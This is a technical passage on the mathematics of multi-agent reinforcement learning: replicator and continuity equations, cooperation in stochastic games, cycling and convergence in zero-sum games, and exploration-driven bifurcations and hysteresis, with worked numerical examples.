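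| Frequency-adjusted Q-learning | Replicator equation plus exploration term | Exact for the average change in estimates while the cap is inactive; approximation for the path |
| Ordinary Q-learning with softmax | Replicator equation plus exploration term | Approximation; the same rest points where all actions are in use |
| Arthur's rule | Replicator equation | Limit as rounds accumulate; can lock in if a reward exceeds C |
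| Roth-Erev learning | Replicator equation with speeds that depend on past rewards | Limit as rounds accumulate |
| Cross learning in batches | Difference-equation form of the replicator equation | Limit as the batch grows, at any permitted step size |

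## Environments with states and large populations of learners

The learners described so far play a single game with fixed payoffs. In most reinforcement learning problems, an agent's action also affects the situation it faces next, and many agents may be learning at once. The replicator equation extends to both cases, but its payoffs and shares mean different things there.

### Why one replicator equation is not enough

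In a stochastic game, also called a Markov game, the environment is always in one of several states. The current state and the agents' actions determine the rewards and the probability of each next state. An agent needs a separate policy for each state, so let x(s, i) be the probability that it plays action i in state s.

The replicator equations for different states have to be coupled, because an action in one state can affect payoffs in later states. A fishing crew that takes a large catch earns more today but may find fewer fish next year. How much that matters depends on all the crews' policies next year, which are also changing. An equation based only on the current state's payoff table would leave out these effects.

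Peter Vrancx, Karl Tuyls and Ronald Westra proposed the first such model in 2008. Their piecewise replicator dynamics divide the space of policies into cells, each with its own set of replicator equations. The equations change when learning moves the agents' policies from one cell to another. In 2009, Daniel Hennes, Tuyls and Matthias Rauterberg introduced state-coupled replicator dynamics, in which each state's equation depends directly on the current policies in all the other states. Barfuss notes that these models use the average reward per round, whereas Q-learning usually discounts later rewards.

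### Long-run value in place of payoff

With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward that arrives k rounds from now counts for γᵏ of its size. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten rounds away counts for about 35%. The long-run value of playing action i in state s is then

Q(s, i) = R(s, i) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, i, s′) V(s′)

Here R(s, i) is the expected immediate reward and T(s, i, s′) is the probability that the next state is s′, both averaged over the other agents' current policies. The value of state s is V(s) = Σᵢ x(s, i) Q(s, i).

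Barfuss, Donges and Kurths (2018), in *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games*, derived learning equations for three standard algorithms that use discounted rewards. They took the large-batch limit, which removes chance and leaves equations in the policies alone, without the agents' value estimates. The algorithms differ in two respects:

| Algorithm | Value assigned to the next state | Exploration term |
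|---|---|---|
| Actor-critic | Average over the agent's current policy | No |
| SARSA | Average over the agent's current policy | Yes |
| Q-learning | Value of the best action | Yes |

For actor-critic learning, the result is multiplicative weights with long-run values as the payoffs. The method works only if the agents never get stuck in one state, because an infinite batch must include infinitely many visits to every state.

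Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, obtained a continuous-time equation by letting value estimates adjust much faster than policies. Without exploration it is

dx(s, i)/dt = x(s, i) [ Q(s, i) − V(s) ]

This is the replicator equation with one population for each agent in each state, so two agents in a two-state environment make up four populations. In simulations of a two-state matching pennies game, the policy steps were 100,000 times smaller than the value steps. The learners stayed close to the predicted path at a discount factor of 0.5. At 0.95, they followed it at first and then diverged, because small differences between paths grow at that discount factor.

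### A two-state prisoner's dilemma

Geng and colleagues also studied a prisoner's dilemma in which defection damages the environment. In the good state, cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives the other agent 5. Mutual cooperation preserves the good state, while any defection leads to the bad state, where both agents receive nothing regardless of what they do. In each round, the environment returns from the bad state to the good state with probability 0.05.

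Suppose both agents cooperate with probability x in the good state. Cooperating costs 1 immediately, and it protects the good state only if the other agent also cooperates. The long-run advantage of cooperating is therefore

Q(cooperate) − Q(defect) = −1 + γx [ V(good) − V(bad) ]

Solving the value equations for γ = 0.9 gives these results:

| Probability of cooperating | V(good) − V(bad) | Future benefit of cooperating | Advantage of cooperating |
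|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| 0.6 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 11.4 | 9.2 | 8.2 |

The advantage changes sign at x = 0.48. Two agents that both start above this threshold learn to cooperate, and two that both start below it learn to defect. The environment turns the prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, because protecting the good state is worthwhile only if the other agent helps.

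Cooperation becomes stable once γ exceeds about 0.20, but at that point the threshold is close to 1. The threshold falls to 0.64 at γ = 0.5 and never goes below about 0.46, however much the agents value the future. Mutual defection remains stable at every discount factor because a lone cooperator lowers its own payoff without preventing the collapse.

Exploration can help the agents escape this trap. At γ = 0.9 and a temperature of 0.5, Geng and colleagues found that only about half of the starting policies led to cooperation. At a temperature of 1.5, all of them did, because exploration kept both agents cooperating often enough for the good state to gain value. But at 5.5, exploration outweighed the rewards, and the equation settled at a point where each agent cooperates only about half the time.

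### How much the future must matter

How much agents value future rewards matters more when each agent can reduce the risk of collapse alone. In *Collective cooperative intelligence*, Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025) analysed a two-agent public goods game in which each defector adds 0.1 to the probability of collapse. After a collapse, both agents lose 5 per round, and the chance of recovery is 0.01 per round. All starting policies led to full defection at discount factors below 0.7 and to full cooperation above 0.85. Between these values, the outcome depended on the starting policies. Unlike in the previous game, cooperating lowers the risk even if the other agent defects, which helps explain why high discount factors remove the defection trap here.

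The outcome can also depend on history. Barfuss, Flack and colleagues slowly raised the discount factor during learning, then lowered it again. The agents switched to cooperation at about 0.83 on the way up and kept cooperating until about 0.7 on the way down. Learning was slowest near the transition. At about 0.75, it took roughly ten times as long as at high discount factors, so an engineer could easily stop a run before the agents settle.

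Another 2026 paper from Geng's group, *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), gives exact conditions for a game in which the agents can repair the damage. Cooperating costs c and gives the other agent b₁ in the good state or b₂ in the bad state, where b₁ is larger. Mutual cooperation preserves or restores the good state, and any defection leads to the bad state. Two cooperative policies can be stable:

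| Policy | Stable if | Threshold for b₁ = 3, b₂ = 1, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in the good state only | γ > c/b₁ | 0.33 |
| Cooperate in both states | γ > c/(b₁ − b₂) | 0.50 |

If both agents always cooperate, an agent that defects once saves c immediately but loses b₁ − b₂ in the next round, after which cooperation restores the good state. Under the other policy, a single defection leaves both agents defecting in the bad state indefinitely. This harsher punishment allows less patient agents to sustain cooperation, but one exploratory mistake is enough to destroy it. In simulations that started from defection, agents consistently learned to cooperate in both states. Defection is also stable, but random variation in the agents' samples allowed them to leave it.

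The paper extends the result to groups of k agents that multiply their contributions by r₁ in the good state or r₂ in the bad state and share the proceeds equally. The probability of collapse is the fraction of agents that defect. If γ(r₁ − r₂) is at least 1, cooperation in both states is stable exactly when

k < r₁ + γ(r₁ − r₂)

With r₁ = 4, r₂ = 1.5 and γ = 0.8, groups of five can sustain cooperation but groups of six cannot. These stability conditions don't show how likely learners are to reach cooperation.

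Another difficulty is that identical agents stay identical under a deterministic equation, as in the hawk-dove game, and only chance could give them opposite roles. This matters in the test game from the state-coupled papers, where two agents play a prisoner's dilemma in each of two states and usually change state when they choose opposite actions. If they take turns exploiting each other, each averages 5 per round, compared with 3.5 for permanent cooperation. Barfuss, Donges and Kurths therefore describe the game as a coordination problem. In their calculations, no algorithm came close to turn-taking when both agents started with uniform policies. With starting probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 instead, all three algorithms learned to take turns above a critical discount factor.

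### Three meanings of "population"

In a large group of learners, "population" can refer to three different things. The table describes them for agents with two actions.

| Object | What describes it | What happens to it under Cross learning |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's policy | A probability x | Follows a replicator equation |
| The group's average policy | A probability x̄ | Follows the replicator equation if all members have the same policy |
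| The distribution of policies | The share of members with each value of x | Follows a continuity equation |

Suppose 80% of the actions in a group are "stag". Every member might hunt stag 80% of the time, or 80% of the members might always hunt stag while the rest always hunt hare. A count of actions in one round can't distinguish these groups. The average determines the whole distribution in the simplest biological model, where each individual has one fixed action, but not in a population of learners, who can each mix actions.

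### The continuity equation for Cross learners

Ratul Lahkar and Robert Seymour derived an equation for the whole distribution in *Reinforcement Learning in Population Games* (2013). In their model, Cross learners from a large group meet at random. Each learner in effect plays against the group's average policy. With two actions, its own policy therefore changes at the rate

v(x) = x(1 − x)Δ

where Δ is the difference in payoff between the two actions against x̄. Let ρ(x, t) be the density of members with policy x at time t. Members never appear or disappear, so the share in any range of policies changes only as members move into or out of that range. This gives

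∂ρ/∂t = −∂(ρv)/∂x

Averaging v over the group shows how the average policy moves:

dx̄/dt = [ x̄(1 − x̄) − Var(x) ] Δ

Here Var(x) is the variance of policies across the group. If all members are identical, the variance is zero and the result is the replicator equation. Otherwise the average moves more slowly, because members with policies near 0 or 1 hardly learn.

Differences in policy within a group can change the outcome as well as the speed of learning. Suppose a row group plays the stag hunt with a column group. Everyone in the column group starts by hunting stag half the time, and the row group averages 80%. If every row member hunts stag 80% of the time, both groups end up hunting hare. Suppose instead that 40% of the row group always hunt stag, 10% always hunt hare and the remaining half hunt stag 80% of the time. The average is still 80%, but it falls only half as fast at first.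 The column group passes the two-thirds threshold before the row average falls below it, and everyone who can still learn ends up hunting stag.

Differences between Cross learners can also last. In the hawk-dove game, the group's average policy approaches an even mix of the two actions, at which both have the same expected payoff. Each learner's policy then stops changing, even if it differs from the average. Lahkar and Seymour gave an example of such lasting differences and showed that, in coordination games with three actions, the initial variance in policies can determine which equilibrium the group reaches.

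### The continuity equation for Q-learners

A Q-learner's policy depends on its value estimates, so the corresponding equation tracks the distribution of estimates across the population. The average estimate is again not enough to determine how the group behaves. At a temperature of 0.1, a group in which everyone values the first action 0.1 above the second plays the first action 73% of the time. If half the members have a gap of 0 and half have a gap of 0.2, the average gap is still 0.1, but the group plays the first action 69% of the time.

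Shuyue Hu and colleagues derived an equation for this distribution in 2019, for many agents playing repeated symmetric games, and developed a continuity equation for population games in 2022. Each agent's estimate of an action's value moves towards the action's average reward at a rate that depends on the agent's own probability of playing that action, as in ordinary Q-learning. *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* (2026) simplifies the calculation by replacing each agent's own probability with the group's average. This loses part of the effect of diversity, because agents that rarely play an action then update its value as fast as those that play it often.

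With the frequency adjustment, Q-learners in the same group become more alike. Differences in their log-odds, ln(x/(1 − x)), halve every 0.69 units of time as old estimates fade, but the differences between Cross learners never shrink.

*Approximation Properties of Evolutionary Dynamics in Continuous-Time Finite State Space Games* (2026) models a large group of players, each of whom has their own state and revises their policy at random times. The model tracks the share of players with each combination of state and policy. As the number of players grows, the random path of these shares converges to the solution of a differential equation. That solution determines the distribution of states and actions, but this distribution is generally not enough to work out which policies the players use.

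### Groups that learn by copying

*Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (Jung, Asnacios and colleagues, 2026) models groups such as swarms of small robots. In this model, a policy is a setting that controls how an agent moves, such as how strongly it responds to an outside force. Each agent remembers a running average of its recent behaviour and calculates a reward from it. When two agents communicate, one copies the other's policy and memory, and the agent with the higher reward is more likely to be copied. Policies also occasionally change at random.

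Let φ(P) be the density of agents with policy P. Averaging over the agents' movements and memories gives

∂φ/∂t = kφ [ R(P) − R̄ ] + M ∂²φ/∂P²

Here k is the rate of copying, R(P) is the average reward of agents with policy P, R̄ is the group's average reward and M is the rate of random change. The first term is a replicator equation for shares of agents, as in biology, and the second term represents mutation. Evolutionary models usually assume the reward function R(P), whereas Jung and colleagues derive it from how the agents move and remember.

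Diversity has opposite effects on Cross learning and copying. For the stag hunt with k = 1 and no mutation, the copying equation becomes dx̄/dt = Var(x)Δ. The next table compares three groups that all average 80% stag.

| Policies in the group | Rate of increase under Cross learning | Rate of increase under copying |
|---|---|---|
| All 80% | 0.064 | 0 |
| Half 95%, half 65% | 0.055 | 0.009 |
| 80% always stag, 20% always hare | 0 | 0.064 |

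The rates of change from Cross learning and from copying always add up to the replicator rate. Cross learning depends on variation within each agent's behaviour, while copying depends on differences between agents.

The same effect appears in Jung and colleagues' equations for the mean and variance of the group's policies. If reward falls with the square of the distance from the best policy, and mutation is negligible, the mean's remaining distance to the best policy is proportional to 1/(1 + λσ²t), where λ is the learning rate, σ² the initial variance and t the time. With λ = 1, a group with an initial variance of 1 closes 80% of the distance in 4 units of time, while a group with the same initial mean and a variance of 0.25 closes half. Mutation keeps the group learning after its initial diversity is gone, but prevents all its members from settling on the best policy.

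Noise can shift the policy that the group learns. In one example, agents aimed for an average speed of 2, but those that responded more strongly to the driving force had noisier memories. The noise lowered their average reward, so the group settled slightly below the target. The formula gives an average speed of 1.95 if memories last one unit of time, and halving the memory time doubles the shortfall. Simulations with 2,000 agents agreed closely with the theory. However, the models are simple, and the theory ignores collisions and correlations between neighbours, which matter in dense swarms.

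An equation of similar form describes a single agent choosing from a continuous range of actions, such as prices. Galstyan's continuous version of the Q-learning equation replaces the list of action probabilities with a probability density, and the sums over actions with integrals. The density describes one agent's behaviour, so two learners have two densities, each changing in response to the other.

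## Cycles in zero-sum games

Agents that follow the replicator equation keep cycling in every zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, where both agents give every action a positive probability. Matching pennies is one such game. The agents cannot settle because the equation keeps their total distance from the equilibrium constant.

### The conserved quantity

Let p and q be the equilibrium policies of the row and column agents. The total distance is the sum of two Kullback-Leibler divergences, also called relative entropies:

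D = D(p‖x) + D(q‖y)

As in the regret calculation, an agent's divergence from a fixed policy changes at a rate equal to the agent's payoff minus what the fixed policy would earn. For the row agent this rate is x·Ay − p·Ay. The column agent's payoffs are the negatives of the row agent's, so its rate is −x·Ay + x·Aq. Adding the two gives

dD/dt = x·Aq − p·Ay

At an interior equilibrium, all the row agent's actions earn the same payoff v against q, since otherwise the agent would gain by dropping the worse ones. Then x·Aq = v for every policy x, and by the same argument p·Ay = v for every policy y. Therefore dD/dt = 0.

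*Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) credits this result to Akin and Losert. The result means that agents starting away from the equilibrium cannot approach it, because D is zero there. They also cannot approach a policy that drops an action, because D would become infinite.

In matching pennies, D equals −½ ln[16x(1 − x)y(1 − y)], so the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) stays constant. Suppose the row agent starts with a 0.8 probability of showing heads and the column agent with 0.5. The product is then 0.04 and D is about 0.22. The column agent's probability of heads falls to 0.2 by the time the row agent's reaches 0.5. The row agent's probability then falls to 0.2, the column agent's rises to 0.8, and the pair returns to its starting point. Both probabilities stay between 0.2 and 0.8 throughout.

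The one-population equation for rock-paper-scissors conserves the product of the three probabilities. Garrido-Merchán simulated it starting from probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, whose product is 0.0350. After 50,000 steps of size 0.0004, a little under two loops, the product was 0.034995 and the probability of rock was 0.419. The product fell slightly because the simulation uses finite steps.

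### What the reward curve hides

In that simulation the average reward is always zero because the population plays a symmetric zero-sum game against itself, so a plot of reward would look the same if the policy had converged. Garrido-Merchán recommends instead measuring exploitability, which is how much a best response could gain. At the starting policy, an opponent that always plays paper earns 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15 per round. The opportunity to exploit the policy never permanently disappears, because the best response changes as the policy rotates.

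With two separate learners, the row agent's reward on the matching pennies loop above swings between −0.2 and 0.2. It averages zero over each loop, so smoothing the reward curve over a few loops hides the cycle. NashConv, the total the agents could gain by each switching to a best response, stays between 0.6 and 0.89.

### Poincaré recurrence

With two actions per agent, a constant D confines the pair of policies to a closed curve. With three actions per agent, the policies have four independent probabilities, so fixing D leaves three dimensions in which they can move. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* that, from almost every starting point, the policies still return infinitely often to points arbitrarily close to where they began, a property called Poincaré recurrence.

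The proof describes each policy by the logarithms of the ratios between its probabilities. These log-ratios stay bounded because D keeps every probability away from zero. The log-ratio ln(xᵢ/xₖ) changes at the rate (Ay)ᵢ − (Ay)ₖ, which depends only on the other agent's policy. The equation therefore preserves volume in these coordinates, meaning that a region of starting points can change shape but not size.

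The equation moves a small region of starting points as time passes. The region's images after one unit of time, two units, three units and so on all have the same volume and lie in a bounded space, so two of them must overlap. Running the equation backwards from the overlap shows that some paths that start in the original region later return to it. Poincaré's theorem extends this to almost all paths that start there.

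The result covers every "follow the regularised leader" rule in continuous time, even if the two agents use different penalties. It also covers networks in which each agent plays zero-sum games against its neighbours. *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos, 2025) describes a recent extension to harmonic games, in which a weighted sum of the agents' advantages over certain fixed policies is always zero.

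If a zero-sum game has no interior equilibrium, D falls until the actions that no equilibrium uses have died out, and the agents then cycle among the remaining actions. For example, if matching pennies has an extra action that always loses, the agents still cycle once that action has died out. These learners all have very low regret, so a regret bound alone does not prove that a group of agents will settle.

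### Why the averages converge

The low regret of these learners already implies that their average policies approach the equilibrium, and the replicator equation shows this directly. Take the equation for the log-ratio of two of the row agent's actions, integrate it from time 0 to time T, and divide by T:

(Aȳ)ᵢ − (Aȳ)ₖ = (1/T) × [ change in ln(xᵢ/xₖ) from 0 to T ]

Here ȳ is the column agent's average policy. The change in the log-ratio is bounded, so the right side shrinks at least as fast as 1/T. In the limit, all the row agent's actions have the same expected payoff against ȳ, which is the condition for an equilibrium policy. On the matching pennies loop above, the column agent's average probability of heads is within 0.69/T of one half. After 100 units of time, this gap is at most 0.007, while the current probability still swings between 0.2 and 0.8.

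Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat (2009), in *Time Average Replicator and Best-Reply Dynamics*, proved that average play converges in all two-player zero-sum games, including those without an interior equilibrium. They showed that a replicator learner's policy at time t is a softmax of its average past payoffs at a temperature of about 1/t. As the temperature falls, the policy approaches a best response to the opponent's average play. When both agents in a zero-sum game respond this way, their average play approaches the set of equilibria.

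Averaging the policies over time doesn't lead to an equilibrium in every game. In rock-paper-scissors with large enough losses relative to wins, the one-population average may instead approach a triangular cycle. With three players, the average may not be an equilibrium even when play repeats exactly. Where the average does reach an equilibrium, an engineer has to store the average policy separately, because no agent is playing it.

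### Finite steps spiral outwards

The conservation law holds only in continuous time. Multiplicative weights with step size α changes xᵢ to xᵢe^(α(Ay)ᵢ)/Z, where Z = Σₖ xₖe^(α(Ay)ₖ). One round therefore changes the row agent's divergence by

ln Z − α p·Ay

Because the exponential function is convex, ln Z is at least α x·Ay. When the two agents' changes are added, the parts proportional to α cancel as before, and the remainder cannot be negative. For small steps it is about

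ΔD ≈ (α²/2) [ Var(Ay) + Var(Bᵀx) ]

where each variance is taken over an agent's action payoffs, weighted by its own policy. The policies move outwards unless every action earns the same.

Near the centre of matching pennies, D grows by a factor of 1 + α² per round:

| Step size | Rounds per loop | Growth of D per loop | Rounds for D to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 63 | 87% | 231 |
| 0.01 | 628 | 6.5% | 23,000 |
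| 0.001 | 6,283 | 0.6% | 2.3 million |

Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't stop it. Cheung proved in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* that D grows without limit at any constant step size up to one quarter. If D stayed bounded, the policies would remain in a region away from both the equilibrium and the edge, where the variances have a positive minimum. D would then rise by at least a fixed amount every round and eventually exceed the bound. In *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey and Piliouras (2018) independently proved a more general version that allows other regularised rules and slowly shrinking steps.

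The motion continues after it reaches the edge. Cheung showed that if the steps are small and the only equilibrium is interior, at least two action probabilities repeatedly fall below any given threshold and recover. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) analyses this irregular motion further.

The average policies can still converge. Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, studied gradient descent with a fixed step size in games with two actions per agent. The policies moved away from the equilibrium, but regret per round tended to zero, so the average policies approached the equilibrium. For multiplicative weights with a fixed step size, the standard bound guarantees only that regret per round falls to a level proportional to the step size.

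Random noise also pushes play outward, even in continuous time. Cauvin and colleagues added random shocks to the payoffs that regularised learners observe. In harmonic games, which include zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, the expected value of the conserved quantity then grows without limit, however weak the noise. Play comes near the edge in finite expected time, but the expected time to return is infinite. Unlike the Cross learners that lock into one pair of actions, these learners do not reliably settle on any smaller set of actions.

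### Exploration spirals inwards

Exploration has the opposite effect. Rescale time so that the selection term of the Q-learning equation runs at the speed of the replicator equation, which multiplies the exploration term by τ. Let p and q now be the policies at a quantal response equilibrium. The payoff terms in dD/dt cancel between the two agents, as they did without exploration, and only the effect of exploration remains:

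dD/dt = −τ [ D(p‖x) + D(x‖p) + D(q‖y) + D(y‖q) ]

The right side is negative everywhere except at p and q. Every path that starts with all actions in use therefore converges to this one point, and D shrinks at least as fast as e^(−τt). Near the centre of matching pennies at a temperature of 0.1, D falls by about 72% each loop.

Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, proved this for networks of any number of agents playing zero-sum games, where each agent can have its own positive temperature. The agents converge to a unique quantal response equilibrium even when the original game has infinitely many Nash equilibria. Gao and Pavel (2018), in *On Passivity, Reinforcement Learning and Higher-Order Learning in Multi-Agent Finite Games*, had already proved convergence, without the explicit rate, for a class of games that includes two-player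 zero-sum games.

The theorem requires every agent to explore. In the experiments of Leonardos and colleagues, one exploring agent was enough in a two-agent version of matching pennies. In a network of seven agents where only three explored, some agents further from those three ended with different policies in different runs.

The price of convergence is that the limit is usually not a Nash equilibrium. The two-agent test game of Leonardos and colleagues has these payoffs, with the row agent's first:

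| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 2, −4 | −2, 4 |
| **Tails** | 0, 0 | 2, −4 |

The column agent's payoffs are −2 times the row agent's, and the theorem allows such rescaling. Solving the softmax equations at three temperatures gives:

| Temperature | Row agent's probability of heads | Column agent's probability of heads | Row agent's gain from a best response | Column agent's gain from a best response |
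|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |

A lower temperature gives a more accurate answer but a slower guaranteed rate of convergence. Leonardos and colleagues therefore suggest starting with plenty of exploration and lowering the temperature slowly, so that the policies follow the moving equilibrium towards a Nash equilibrium. Some game-playing agents use a related form of regularised training.

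Finite steps limit how low the temperature can go, because they push the learners outwards while exploration pulls them inwards. If Q-learners in matching pennies update all their estimates every round with average rewards, they spiral inwards near the centre only when the step size α is below 2τ²/(1 + τ²), where τ is the temperature. This limit is about 0.02 at a temperature of 0.1 and 0.005 at 0.05, even before random rewards add noise.

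### Convergence of the current policy

Optimistic multiplicative weights can bring the current policies to a Nash equilibrium without exploration. It replaces the latest payoffs uₜ with 2uₜ − uₜ₋₁, which extrapolates the most recent change and so partly anticipates the opponent's next move. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) proved this convergence in *Last-Iterate Convergence*. For small steps, D falls each round by about as much as it rises under the ordinary rule.

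This convergence can be extremely slow. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, traced the slowness to the variances in the formula for ΔD. When an agent plays one action almost all the time, the variance of its action payoffs under its own policy is close to zero, so D hardly falls. The policies stay this way for long periods if the equilibrium is close to a pure action. In the hardest games, the rate of convergence is proportional to e^(−1/δ), where δ is the smallest probability in the equilibrium. This factor is 0.14 for δ = 0.5 and 0.00005 for δ = 0.1.

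How serious this is depends on how success is measured. Lazarsfeld and colleagues proved that, for any number of rounds T, there is a game with two actions per agent in which the policies stay far from the equilibrium in all T rounds, even from a uniform start. Yet in every two-action game with an interior equilibrium, at least one of the first T policy pairs is hard to exploit. The agents' combined gain from switching to best responses against that pair is at most proportional to √(log T / T). An engineer who needs a policy that is hard to exploit can therefore get one long before the policies are near the equilibrium, but has to identify the round that produced it.

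These results assume that each agent learns what every action would have earned. With this information, the current policies of some optimistic methods converge exponentially, while the error of their averages shrinks only as 1/t, according to *The Harder Path* (2026). Averages converge faster than current policies when agents see only the payoffs of the actions they play and cannot communicate. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (2026) reports that the error of the current policies can then shrink no faster than t^(−1/4), a limit Fiegel and colleagues established in 2025, compared with t^(−1/2) for averages. At these rates, cutting the error to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds for the current policies but only 100 times as many for the averages.

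## Bifurcations caused by exploration and by the number of agents

Q-learners with a positive temperature have a single rest point in a zero-sum game. Games that reward coordination can have several rest points at low temperatures, and a small rise in temperature can remove the one where the agents have settled. Adding agents can also change the number of rest points, because each agent then responds to more learners.

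### One bifurcation in full

Suppose two agents each receive 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. If the column agent plays the first action with probability y, the row agent earns y from the first action and 1 − y from the second, a difference of 2y − 1. Each agent's probability of playing the first action rises with the other's, so at a rest point the two probabilities must be equal. The Q-learning equation therefore comes to rest where

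ln(x/(1 − x)) = (2x − 1)/τ

The even mix, x = 0.5, solves this equation at every temperature. The slopes of the two sides determine whether there are other solutions. The left side has slope 4 at x = 0.5 and gets steeper as x approaches 1, where the left side goes to infinity. The right side is a straight line with slope 2/τ. If τ is at least 0.5, the line stays below the curve for all x between 0.5 and 1, so the even mix is the only solution. If τ is below 0.5, the line is above the curve just past x = 0.5 and crosses it once before x reaches 1. By symmetry, there is a matching solution below 0.5.

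| Temperature | Rest points | Reward at the outer rest points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | – |
| 0.49 | 0.38, 0.5, 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 0.45 | 0.24, 0.5, 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 0.4 | 0.145, 0.5, 0.855 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.046, 0.5, 0.954 | 0.91 |

At the even mix the reward is 0.5.

To see which rest points are stable, suppose both agents lean slightly towards the first action, so that ln(x/(1 − x)) has a small value z and the payoff difference is about z/2. If time is scaled so that selection acts at the same speed as in the replicator equation, selection increases z at a rate of z/2 and exploration reduces it at a rate of τz. The lean fades at temperatures above 0.5. Below 0.5, it grows until the agents reach one of the outer rest points, and their starting policies determine which one. Learning is slow near the critical temperature because the two effects almost cancel. A small lean takes about 7 units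 of time to double at a temperature of 0.4, and about 69 at 0.49.

If the agents have different temperatures, the outer rest points exist when the product of the two temperatures is below 0.25. An agent with a temperature of 0.2 can therefore keep to a shared convention with a partner whose temperature is anything below 1.25.

### Hysteresis

The outer rest points branch off smoothly from the even mix because neither action is safer than the other. Kianercy and Galstyan found that in most coordination games two of the three rest points instead appear together, some distance from the third. The stag hunt is one of these games. With the payoffs used earlier, hunting stag earns 3y − 2 more than hunting hare, so the rest points satisfy

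ln(x/(1 − x)) = (3x − 2)/τ

At low temperatures there is a stable rest point near "always stag", another near "always hare" and an unstable one between them. As the temperature rises, the stag rest point and the unstable one move towards each other. They meet at x ≈ 0.88 when the temperature is about 0.32 and disappear in a saddle-node bifurcation.

The table shows two agents that start out hunting stag. The temperature rises to 1 and then falls again, slowly enough for the agents to settle at each value.

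| Temperature | Probability of stag on the way up | Probability of stag on the way down |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.00005 |
| 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.001 |
| 0.35 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Lowering the temperature doesn't bring the agents back, because the hare rest point exists at every temperature and they stay at it. This dependence on past settings is called hysteresis. In this case it reduces each agent's reward by about a quarter, from nearly 4 to 3.

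In other games, the agents gain. Kianercy and Galstyan's version of the stag hunt gives each agent a reward of 6 if both hunt stag and 2 if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 3. Agents that start by hunting hare leave that rest point at a temperature of about 0.73 and hunt stag from then on, even after the temperature falls again, so their reward rises from 2 to 6. In both versions, the risk-dominant equilibrium survives. In a symmetric game with two actions, this is the equilibrium whose action earns more against a partner that chooses at random.

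### All games with two agents and two actions

Kianercy and Galstyan classified every game of this size in two steps. They first determined whether each agent's first action becomes more or less attractive as the other agent plays its own first action more often. They then checked for a dominant action, which earns more whatever the other agent does.

| Incentives | Nash equilibria | Rest points at positive temperatures |
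|---|---|---|
| Change in opposite directions, as in matching pennies | One | One |
| Change in the same direction, and neither agent has a dominant action, as in the stag hunt and the hawk-dove game | Three | Three at low temperatures, one at high temperatures |
| Change in the same direction, and at least one agent has a dominant action, as in the prisoner's dilemma | One | One at equal temperatures; in some games, three at certain unequal temperatures |

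Exploration makes the learners always converge to one of these rest points. If each policy is written as its log-odds, any region of policy pairs loses area at a rate equal to the sum of the two temperatures. The area inside a closed loop would stay constant, so the agents can't cycle forever. This argument is specific to softmax choice. Kianercy and Galstyan contrast it with earlier work on agents that play their highest-valued action except for occasional random choices. Those agents might never settle from some starting points in the prisoner's dilemma.

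The last row of the table allows for rest points that match no Nash equilibrium. In an example with the payoff ratios that Kianercy and Galstyan used, the row agent's first action is dominant. It earns 1.1 more than the second if the column agent plays its first action, but only 0.1 more otherwise. The column agent prefers its first action only if the row agent plays its first action more than 80% of the time. In the only Nash equilibrium, both agents play their first actions.

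If the row agent has a temperature of 0.4 and the column agent has one close to zero, the agents can settle at either of two stable rest points. At the first, the row agent plays its first action 94% of the time and the column agent almost always plays its own first action. At the second, the row agent plays its first action only 56% of the time and the column agent almost never plays its own. The column agent doesn't switch at the second point because the row agent chooses too randomly to make switching worthwhile. As long as the column agent doesn't switch, the row agent's first action earns only 0.1 more than its other action, so the row agent keeps choosing almost at random. Both points are stable if the row agent's temperature is between about 0.07 and 0.79. An engineer who finds learners at the second point could mistake it for an equilibrium of the game, but it disappears if the row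 agent's temperature falls below this range.

### How much exploration can gain or lose

Catastrophe theory is the branch of mathematics that studies sudden jumps caused by smooth changes in a parameter. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, used it to prove that a temporary period of exploration can raise or lower agents' final rewards by any factor. Their proof of the loss uses this game, where M can be as large as one likes:

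| | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| **First** | 2M, 2M | 0, 2M − 1 |
| **Second** | 2M − 1, 0 | 2, 2 |

The first action earns 3y − 2 more than the second, as in the stag hunt, and M cancels out. The learners therefore follow the same paths for every M and leave the better equilibrium at the same temperature, about 0.32. With M = 1,000, each agent's reward then falls from 2,000 to 2. Changing the two zeros to 1.5 makes the first action risk-dominant, and exploration then moves agents from the equilibrium with reward 2 to the one with reward 2M.

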